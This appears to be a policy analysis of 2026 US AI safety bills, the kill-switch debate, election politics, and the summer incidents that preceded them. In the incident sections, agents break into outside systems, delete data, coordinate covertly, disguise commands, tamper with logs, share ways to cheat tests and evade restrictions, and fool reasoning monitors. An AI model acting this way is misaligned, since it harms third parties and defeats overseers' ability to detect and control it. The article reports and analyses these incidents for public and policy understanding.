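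The bill's test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can reliably estimate either, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits justify a large risk. Much would therefore depend on the verifiers' judgment. The bill tries to protect that judgment by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and letting the government revoke their licenses, but developers would choose and hire them.

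A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary, not the verifier, could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. These powers made the bill considerably stronger than SB 53, which has no comparable powers.

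Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not require. Other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill had other weaknesses that got less attention than preemption. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, but could only raise the thresholds for coverage, not lower them. This official could therefore not extend the law to dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power. The secretary of commerce, a member of Trump's cabinet, would appoint the under secretary. The verification requirement would also start slowly. The government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier.

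The bill's preemption of state law was narrower than the June draft's but had no end date. States could not impose new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate the use of AI and apply general laws. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, confirmed that the targets were the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill also omitted the June draft's whistleblower protections. California's own protections would probably survive, because they concern disclosures by employees rather than those required of developers.

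The Democratic sponsors defended the FRONTIER Act as the bill Congress could pass. Peters said comments on the June draft had improved it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Subramanyam called AI "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but wanted something that could become law. That argument was reasonable while Republicans held both houses, but it became much weaker when Democrats won them in November. Trahan later revised the bill.

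### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), so the panel's quarrel with Trahan was not over working with Republicans. The bill left state AI safety laws alone, and both Carson's group and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had opposed the June draft over preemption, supported it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Companies that used their models only internally would be exempt, and it is unclear from the bill whether a covered company would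 need a kill switch for models it hadn't released.

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems. The bill's text requires four abilities: to stop a model from running, to cut off its users, to suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and to shut the system down. It does not require throttling, which means slowing a model or giving it less computing power. Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring throttling and other partial measures, such as disabling one capability or switching to an older version. These measures could matter a great deal if a hospital or power company depended on the model.

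The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after deciding that a serious incident had occurred, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The qualifying incidents are:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
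- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last item could describe many ordinary failures of AI agents, though the response would have to be proportionate. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but would have to obey in the meantime. Violating the act could cost up to $2 million a day, and violating the rules on emergency orders could cost up to $20 million.

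Lieu's office cited a case from that month in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) noted that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the bill was not a response to it. The bill may not cover the case, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. A court would have to decide whether that exclusion still applied after the model had left the test environment.

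Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time for a law about emergencies. As with SB 1047, a shutdown would not affect copies of a model on computers the company doesn't control. The act would be most useful when a model is still on its developer's servers and the developer is slow or unwilling to turn it off.

The Kill Switch Act also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order in the kind of emergency the Kill Switch Act is meant for.

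### Eleven bills and no floor votes

In August, Lieu said the Kill Switch Act had to pass that year. But on 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act was still in the energy and commerce committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

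A bill that a committee approves may never get a vote in the full House, because the majority's leaders control the schedule. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-September, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House passed a bill about data centers' electricity costs on 16 September, but it only required state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of new power, according to an Associated Press report that Saxena's outlet carried. In early November, AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that the Republican-led Congress had declined to pass legislation restricting AI.

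## Summer 2026: AI agents act without authorization

Two days before Obernolte and Lieu introduced their bills, OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Over the next seven weeks, Anthropic, the British government and outside researchers reported more cases of agents acting on real computer systems without permission. These cases are the main evidence for the Democrats' claim that frontier models now act on their own.

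Most of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer gives an agent a hacking exercise to find out how dangerous the model could be if misused. Testers usually turn off some of the safeguards in customers' versions, because those would hide what the model can do. The agents therefore had instructions to attack certain systems, but not the ones they ended up attacking.

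### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents behind the intrusion ran on a research model that the company never planned to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. From 13 to 19 July, agents broke into part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

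OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examine what the agents had done. They published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them had worked together on the attack, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026). Ajeya Cotra had expected to find a few escaped agents. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another, apparently as a small-scale trial.

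In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been after the test's answers. Later investigations found that, within four hours, the agents had a way to get the answer to any task without solving it. But some kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer, and they wanted to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on such tasks, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

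Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI told the company that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm had gone off only on 19 July, but its staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later conceded that early signals could have led to a faster response, and called the incident a "warning shot".

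### Anthropic's three cases, and a fourth

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the exercises.

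- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and took passwords and several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and the model went on to enter a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once its recorded reasoning concluded that the target was real.

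Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed the incidents. Anthropic hadn't noticed them either until it looked for them, and Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that nothing suggested the company's systems would ever have caught them.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty set-up. On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. It had found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records.

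New experiments had undermined the July explanation too. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, but its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most of its re-runs, so its stopping, the most reassuring result in the July account, may have been luck. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as well as to the open connection. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

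In a simulated exercise of the same kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic questions how well simulations predict real-world behavior.

Anthropic said it had rushed its first conclusions, which it later revised, in order to disclose quickly. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours. Many first reports written that quickly would turn out to be wrong, so regulators would need a second report as well.

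### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it tested seven models in a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with 122 runs in all. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total aimed at real people and organizations.

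The worst case was the one involving false identities, which CBS News reported. The agent, running on Mythos 5, submitted its malicious code to a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on people being alert.

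AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The activity had been able to continue for three days because nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI published its report on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta disclosed a similar case of its own at about the same time.

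Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about a fifth of the 43 in which AISI used it. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in. Neither rate is much evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI's agents had open internet access and no instructions about what not to do there, and in some runs a mistake in the set-up made the task look impossible within the rules. But AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

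### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it had about 20 edits in the previous decade. Starting in May 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that the agents had used the site to share ways of cheating on tests, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When a moderator started deleting the pages in June, the agents made backup pages.

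OpenAI has not explained what the agents' task was. The researchers who found the agents think the task was to answer hard research questions, with permission to read the web but not to post on it (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). Some of the questions were about obscure statistics, such as cancer rates in Iowa.

The damage was slight. The site's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Satter and Seetharaman described the agents' similar use of more than ten other sites as closer to spam than to hacking. But nobody appears to have asked the agents on the wiki to attack anything. The episode therefore doesn't fit the easy explanation for the other three, that agents trained and told to hack will sometimes hack the wrong target. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, made this point to Reuters.

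The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized activity by agents. OpenAI had probably known about them for some time. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and two people told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" the day after the Reuters story. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

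### How long disclosure took

| Incident | Began | Became public | Who reported it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | 9 September | Anthropic |
| British test | 25 July | 4 August | AISI |
| German wiki | May | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters |

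Most of the delay in disclosing Anthropic's first three cases arose because the company hadn't noticed them. It published within a week of finding them, as AISI did with its own. OpenAI, however, seems to have known about the wiki case and kept quiet.

No American law required any of these companies to tell the public. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. His account is consistent with SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting *misalignment*, meaning AI behavior that departs from what people intended, and promised to publish its own framework.

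European law is stricter, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Union within 15 days, and the worst ones within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Officials in Brussels may therefore have known about the wiki before anyone in Congress, even though two House Democrats had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face breach.

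The outside investigation of that breach was also limited. OpenAI set the terms, giving the three researchers six days on its premises and about a week of events to study. They could not examine the break-in to OpenAI's own network. METR took no payment, but David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups still depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI still disclosed more than it had to. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would need a developer's goodwill to be hired, but not to see its records.

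### The warnings of September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the AI industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had said publicly that AI's threat to human survival was getting too little attention. One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself.

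After investigating the Hugging Face attack, Cotra predicted that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting operation running inside an AI company. She judged the attack to be more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

These are personal estimates, and there is no widely accepted figure for how likely such disasters are or when they might happen. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, found that AI systems showed early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It came out in February, before the incidents, so that finding may be out of date. Cotra's period ends in about March 2027 and Amodei's runs from March to September 2027, so both will end while the new Congress is debating its bills.

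Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' products. That is hard to believe of the intrusion, which the victim announced first, or of the wiki episode, which OpenAI did not mention until journalists did. The suspicion is more plausible for the warnings, since a chief executive who calls the technology powerful enough to take over the internet is also advertising it. It is less plausible for Coxon, who quit, and for the employees at both companies whose alarm reporters described in November.

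### The dispute over "rogue"

News reports often called the agents "rogue". Veiga defines a rogue agent as one that acts beyond the task it was given, and all four incidents fit that definition. The word also suggests a machine with plans of its own, and Moody calls it unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues.

The computer scientist Cal Newport develops the objection most fully. His *Has AI Gone Rogue?* explains that an agent is a program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats, sometimes for days. Language models learn to produce plausible text, and a plausible plan for passing a hacking test may well include stealing the answers. A junior engineer would understand that stealing them defeats the purpose of the test. Newport compares the companies to someone who straps a weed cutter to a dog and lets it loose in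 the yard. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged the neighbors' cars, the owner would be at fault. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, likewise told Reuters that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it".

The description "software pursuing its assigned task" fits Anthropic's cases well, because its models never left the exercise they had been given. It fits the Hugging Face case less well. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. According to Cotra, some risked failing their tasks so that other agents could learn something. One agent's recorded reasoning included the line "This is arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. A program can do all of this without malice or understanding, but the description is inaccurate for agents that dropped their tasks.

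The people who defend strong language care more about the danger than the wording. Krueger's March 2026 commentary for Fortune, "Rogue AI is already here", argued that an agent could do anything a person could do on a computer. Newport does not really dispute that. He calls it "spectacularly negligent" to leave such systems running unwatched, and expects agents of this design to keep behaving erratically whatever their makers do. His diagnosis is, if anything, more worrying for legislators, because a rebellious machine might be a rare accident, whereas AI companies sell agents of the design he describes to the public every day.

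Saying that a company's agent "went rogue" can deflect blame by making the company sound like another victim. Newport suspects this suits the companies, because people who are scared of AI are less likely to be angry with its makers.

### Whether people could stop the agents

None of the four incidents was clearly a loss of control. AISI shut its test down within an hour, Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and the wiki edits ended once OpenAI apparently found out about them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun before the summer, includes no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence.

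The events of early July come closer. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline the system its agents had been misusing and cancelled the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents were again on the internet and exchanging messages. OpenAI did not know that its fix had failed. But it could have left the tests off, and no report suggests that the agents prevented it from shutting them down when it began to do so on 19 July.

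Detecting unauthorized actions was the weak point. Agents had some success at hiding them, and more capable agents might have more. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs. Anthropic tested its newer monitoring tools on the records of its own incidents, and the tools that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. But a tool that reviews a model's written reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning described the internet as simulated and the tool treated that as true. Nolan reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's next model, Astra, reveals much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did.

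These incidents pose a problem for the Kill Switch Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could have switched off their agents at any point, but for most of that time they did not know they had a reason to. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had a reason but let the test run.

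## September to November 2026: AI risk enters the campaign

Most Democrats treated AI as a jobs issue in 2025, but in the second week of September 2026, less than two months before the midterms, many started talking about human survival. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm in Congress at what Anthropic insiders had said that week. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat said.

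Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, which gave Democrats a position to campaign against. In *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, Colvin (2026) reported that several potential candidates for the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination responded within days. One of them, Gavin Newsom, was governor of California, where the biggest AI companies are based.

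### Newsom's order

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September directing state agencies to speed up two AI laws he had signed the week before, and to recommend stronger ones by 16 November. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of the ideas he wanted them to study, including a kill switch, came from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024. In his veto message he had asked for regulation to be based on better evidence, and the summer's incidents provided some. They also made the subject popular, so it is hard to tell how much he was responding to the evidence and how much to public opinion.

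According to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), the agencies and their expert advisers would consider:

- an emergency shutoff for frontier models, which an independent organization might check on an ongoing basis
- independent verifiers working on site at the companies
- outside checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
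- a wider definition of the safety incidents companies must report, to include loss of control

The wider definition would help close the gap in SB 53 that lets companies not report most losses of control that hurt nobody.

SB 813, the more important of the two new laws, requires a state agency to designate independent verification organizations, but under its terms no developer has to hire one. Its author, state Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Some news coverage made the law sound stronger than it is. Colvin described it as calling for independent oversight and kill switches, but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains nothing about shutting models down. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry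 of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

A company might still volunteer for an audit, because SB 813 lets a court consider the audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from the company's AI, though it would not settle the case. A company can pay its verifier market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule doesn't stop a company from choosing the verifier it expects to be most lenient.

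The law is also slow. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers, and each verifier's first annual report is due no sooner than a year after the state designates it, so the first reports might not appear until 2029. Newsom could tell the agency to hurry, but only the legislature could make verification compulsory. Technology trade associations opposed even the voluntary version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, though the state Senate approved the final text 37 to 0.

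Newsom named four outside advisers on 23 September: Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their work contributed to a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. The report goes much further than SB 813. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

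Under the report's proposal, the state would hold the power to impose a cap in reserve until AI systems doing AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that supports most of the report, quotes this sentence from it: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report and said it included a ban on recursive self-improvement, which overstates the cap.

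The campaigners want a cap immediately, because by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. They have a point about timing, since OpenAI and Anthropic went weeks or months without noticing what their own agents were doing, and a state agency would know less than they did. A cap triggered by evidence of danger could therefore work only if the state could see the companies' internal research. The report calls for such transparency, which may eventually matter more than the cap.

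None of these proposals is law yet. In September Newsom raised the idea of a special session of the legislature, and safety groups were still asking for one after the report came out. Newsom may run for president on the proposals, but his term ends in January, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will have to get them passed. Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation then, saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

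### Shapiro, Ossoff and the Senate candidates

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania spoke at an AI conference in Pittsburgh the day before Newsom signed the order. He asked for federal rules requiring independent oversight and more transparency, and wanted the United States to press China for "practical guardrails" (Koscinski and Potter, *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*, 2026). He said that with tough rules, it was not "inevitable" that AI would take over the world or that someone would "misuse it to kill us" (KYW Newsradio, *Gov. Shapiro calls for AI safeguards that ‘prioritize safety above all else’*, 2026).

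A month earlier, Shapiro had complained in CBS News' *Shapiro on placing guardrails on AI data centers in Pennsylvania* (2026) about data center developers who were "trying to bulldoze our community". He could do much less than Newsom about frontier models. The state order he cited in his speech covers Pennsylvania's own use of generative AI, and he acknowledged that the larger problem needed national and international leadership.

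Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election in a state Trump won in 2024, told a rally that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", prepare the country for bioterrorism, demand legislation from Congress and lead the world toward an AI treaty. Newsom and Shapiro wanted independent third parties to check the companies. Ossoff's inspectors would presumably work for the government instead, so they would not need the companies' business.

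Both of his main ideas would be hard to carry out. A president would probably need a new law, or the companies' consent, to station inspectors in private laboratories. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and it would achieve little unless China joined.

Mark Kelly, another possible presidential candidate, said he would introduce a bill to create a workers' fund financed by industry, like the one he had proposed in 2025. His fellow senator from Arizona, Ruben Gallego, called AI "a true existential threat" and asked the Senate's Republican leaders to set up a select committee as soon as possible.

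The most drastic proposals came from Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for an open Senate seat in Michigan. He wanted to halt frontier research, create a new regulatory agency and turn AI companies into public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders'. He would also have banned AI from denying medical care, deciding whom to hire or dismiss, or firing weapons. The public benefit requirement is the weakest of these proposals, because Anthropic is already a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, and that did not prevent the summer's incidents.

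Two days after Amodei, El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also called for slowing AI down, to give the government time to catch up and put stricter guardrails in place. Supporting Trump's position had therefore not become a test of loyalty for every Republican candidate, at least in a close race.

### The objection from the left

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Democrats came from *The American Prospect*, a magazine on their own side. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote that the warnings had created "the most hostile setting for sound public policy: mass panic", and asked why Congress should panic when the government could use the laws it already has.

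They also suspected the companies' motives. Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money very fast, and if everyone slowed down together, each company could spend less without falling behind its rivals. Amodei had suggested that the largest companies should be allowed to coordinate on a more moderate pace, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up an organization to write their own standards. Wimbish and Dayen called this "cartelization".

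The argument about existing law has some merit. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads people about its safety practices. People can sue a developer for negligence if its AI agent damages their property, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The main federal law against hacking is harder to apply, because its central offenses require that a person intended the unauthorized access, and no such person has emerged in the summer's incidents.

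But nearly all of these laws apply only after harm has occurred. A court can make OpenAI pay for a damaged server, but compensation would be worth very little after a pandemic. Lawsuits also depend on someone discovering what happened, and neither of the victims Anthropic first reached had noticed anything. Reich, one of Newsom's advisers, joked that the cafeteria at a frontier developer gets more oversight than the models do. Health inspectors visit kitchens before anyone gets sick, but no American inspector does the same at AI companies.

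The suspicion about money is plausible but doesn't settle much. The weekend before the article appeared, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year "given everything happening with safety". A company that badly needed cash would not normally put off raising it, although a public offering would also have forced OpenAI to open its accounts. There is also evidence of danger besides the companies' own statements. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on itself, and a British government body reported its own failed test. Wimbish and Dayen themselves mention a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

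The fear of a cartel is better grounded, but it is a reason for regulation. If Congress set a legal limit on the pace of AI development, the companies would not need to agree on one in private, and officials who answer to voters would decide when to lift it. The companies could still lobby for limits that suited them.

Perhaps the hardest part of the objection to answer is that frightened legislators can write bad laws, and are more likely to without technical staff. Three days later the same magazine published Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), which argued that Congress should rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995. That would be worth doing whichever side is right about the danger, but it would take time that Wiener, among others, thinks the country does not have.

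### The October letter

In October, Zoe Lofgren and other House Democratic committee leaders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which now also develops AI models. They asked the companies to describe their security practices and to report instances of their AI tools doing things their designers had not intended, Reuters reported on 6 November. The report mentioned no replies.

House Democrats had sent questions only to OpenAI in August. By October they had reason to ask everyone, since Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases. The request was much wider than the reporting duty in SB 53, and may have been too wide to answer properly. An agent that deletes the wrong file has done something its designers didn't intend, and a large developer could probably find thousands of such cases in a week. A company that wanted to be unhelpful could send a few cases it had already published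 or a huge number of trivial ones.

In January, many of the members of Congress who wrote the letter are likely to become committee chairs, and they could then subpoena answers to the same questions. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in the week of the election that Congress should call AI executives to testify under oath.

### What the polls measured

Many Americans were worried about AI before the events of September. Colvin cites two Pew Research Center surveys from June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In one, about half of American adults were "more concerned than excited" about the growing use of AI in daily life. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so, and over the previous few years their concern had grown while Republicans' had fallen. In the other, about 7 in 10 adults expected AI to cause job losses in the United States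 over the next 20 years, up 7 percentage points from 2024.

Neither question was about catastrophe. A Reuters poll published in October came closer, finding that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough and wanted new government regulations. That supports the Democrats' general position, though respondents may have had different risks in mind when asked about "the risks of AI".

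The Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of people wanted guardrails also found that 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, Newsweek reported. Both Ossoff and *The American Prospect* could cite that finding, because a voter who distrusts Altman may want inspectors in his laboratories or may assume that his talk of danger is a sales pitch.

These polls measured opinions about AI, but a large majority can favor regulation even if few of them would change their vote to get it. As reported, none of the questions required a choice between AI and other issues, such as the cost of living or health care.

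### The industry's money

The best-known example of campaign spending on AI was the effort to defeat Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill there. When he ran for Congress, AI companies angry about the bill spent millions of dollars against him. He lost the Democratic primary in the summer, though the spending may not have been the reason he lost. Colvin reported in September that some candidates in local races feared the same kind of spending.

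Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, argued that technology executives write the laws that are supposed to regulate them and set up political groups to fund politicians. He doubted that Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it".

The results in November were less bleak. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that pro-safety groups had done well. Members of the new Congress will therefore be less afraid of industry money. The results are weaker evidence that spending by pro-safety groups wins elections, because campaign groups often support candidates who were likely to win anyway, and any group that backed mostly Democrats would have done well in 2026.

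### Did AI move votes?

Democrats won both houses by wide margins on 3 November. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election, which is enough to explain why Democrats gained them. Showing that AI affected the size of their win would take careful surveys of voters.

Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". The clearest support for that comes from ballot measures on data centers, because they let people vote directly on something related to AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states, nearly all of which went against the industry.

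It is less clear that they were voting about AI's dangers. Opponents of data centers talk mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. Bores thinks people put all their worries about AI into fighting data centers because that is where "AI is meeting democracy" for the first time. He is probably right about some voters, but it would be hard to distinguish them from neighbors who would have objected just as strongly to a noisy warehouse.

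The congressional races offer less support. Transformer concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. At a September rally in New York's competitive 17th district, the crowd cheered when the Democratic candidate, Cait Conley, promised to ban data centers, but according to Colvin nobody directly mentioned AI or its risks. In Michigan, El-Sayed put existential risk near the center of his campaign and won. But his opponent had also called for a slowdown, so voters who cared only about slowing AI had little reason to prefer either candidate, unless the details of their plans mattered.

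Wiener's victory in San Francisco is also poor evidence. The city is so Democratic that a Republican had almost no chance of taking Pelosi's seat, and Wiener was a well-known state senator with a long record on housing and other subjects. His win does at least show, contrary to what Bores's defeat had suggested, that a politician can write two AI safety bills, fight the industry over both and still win in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

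Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. They also worried that the industry's huge spending would not pay off.

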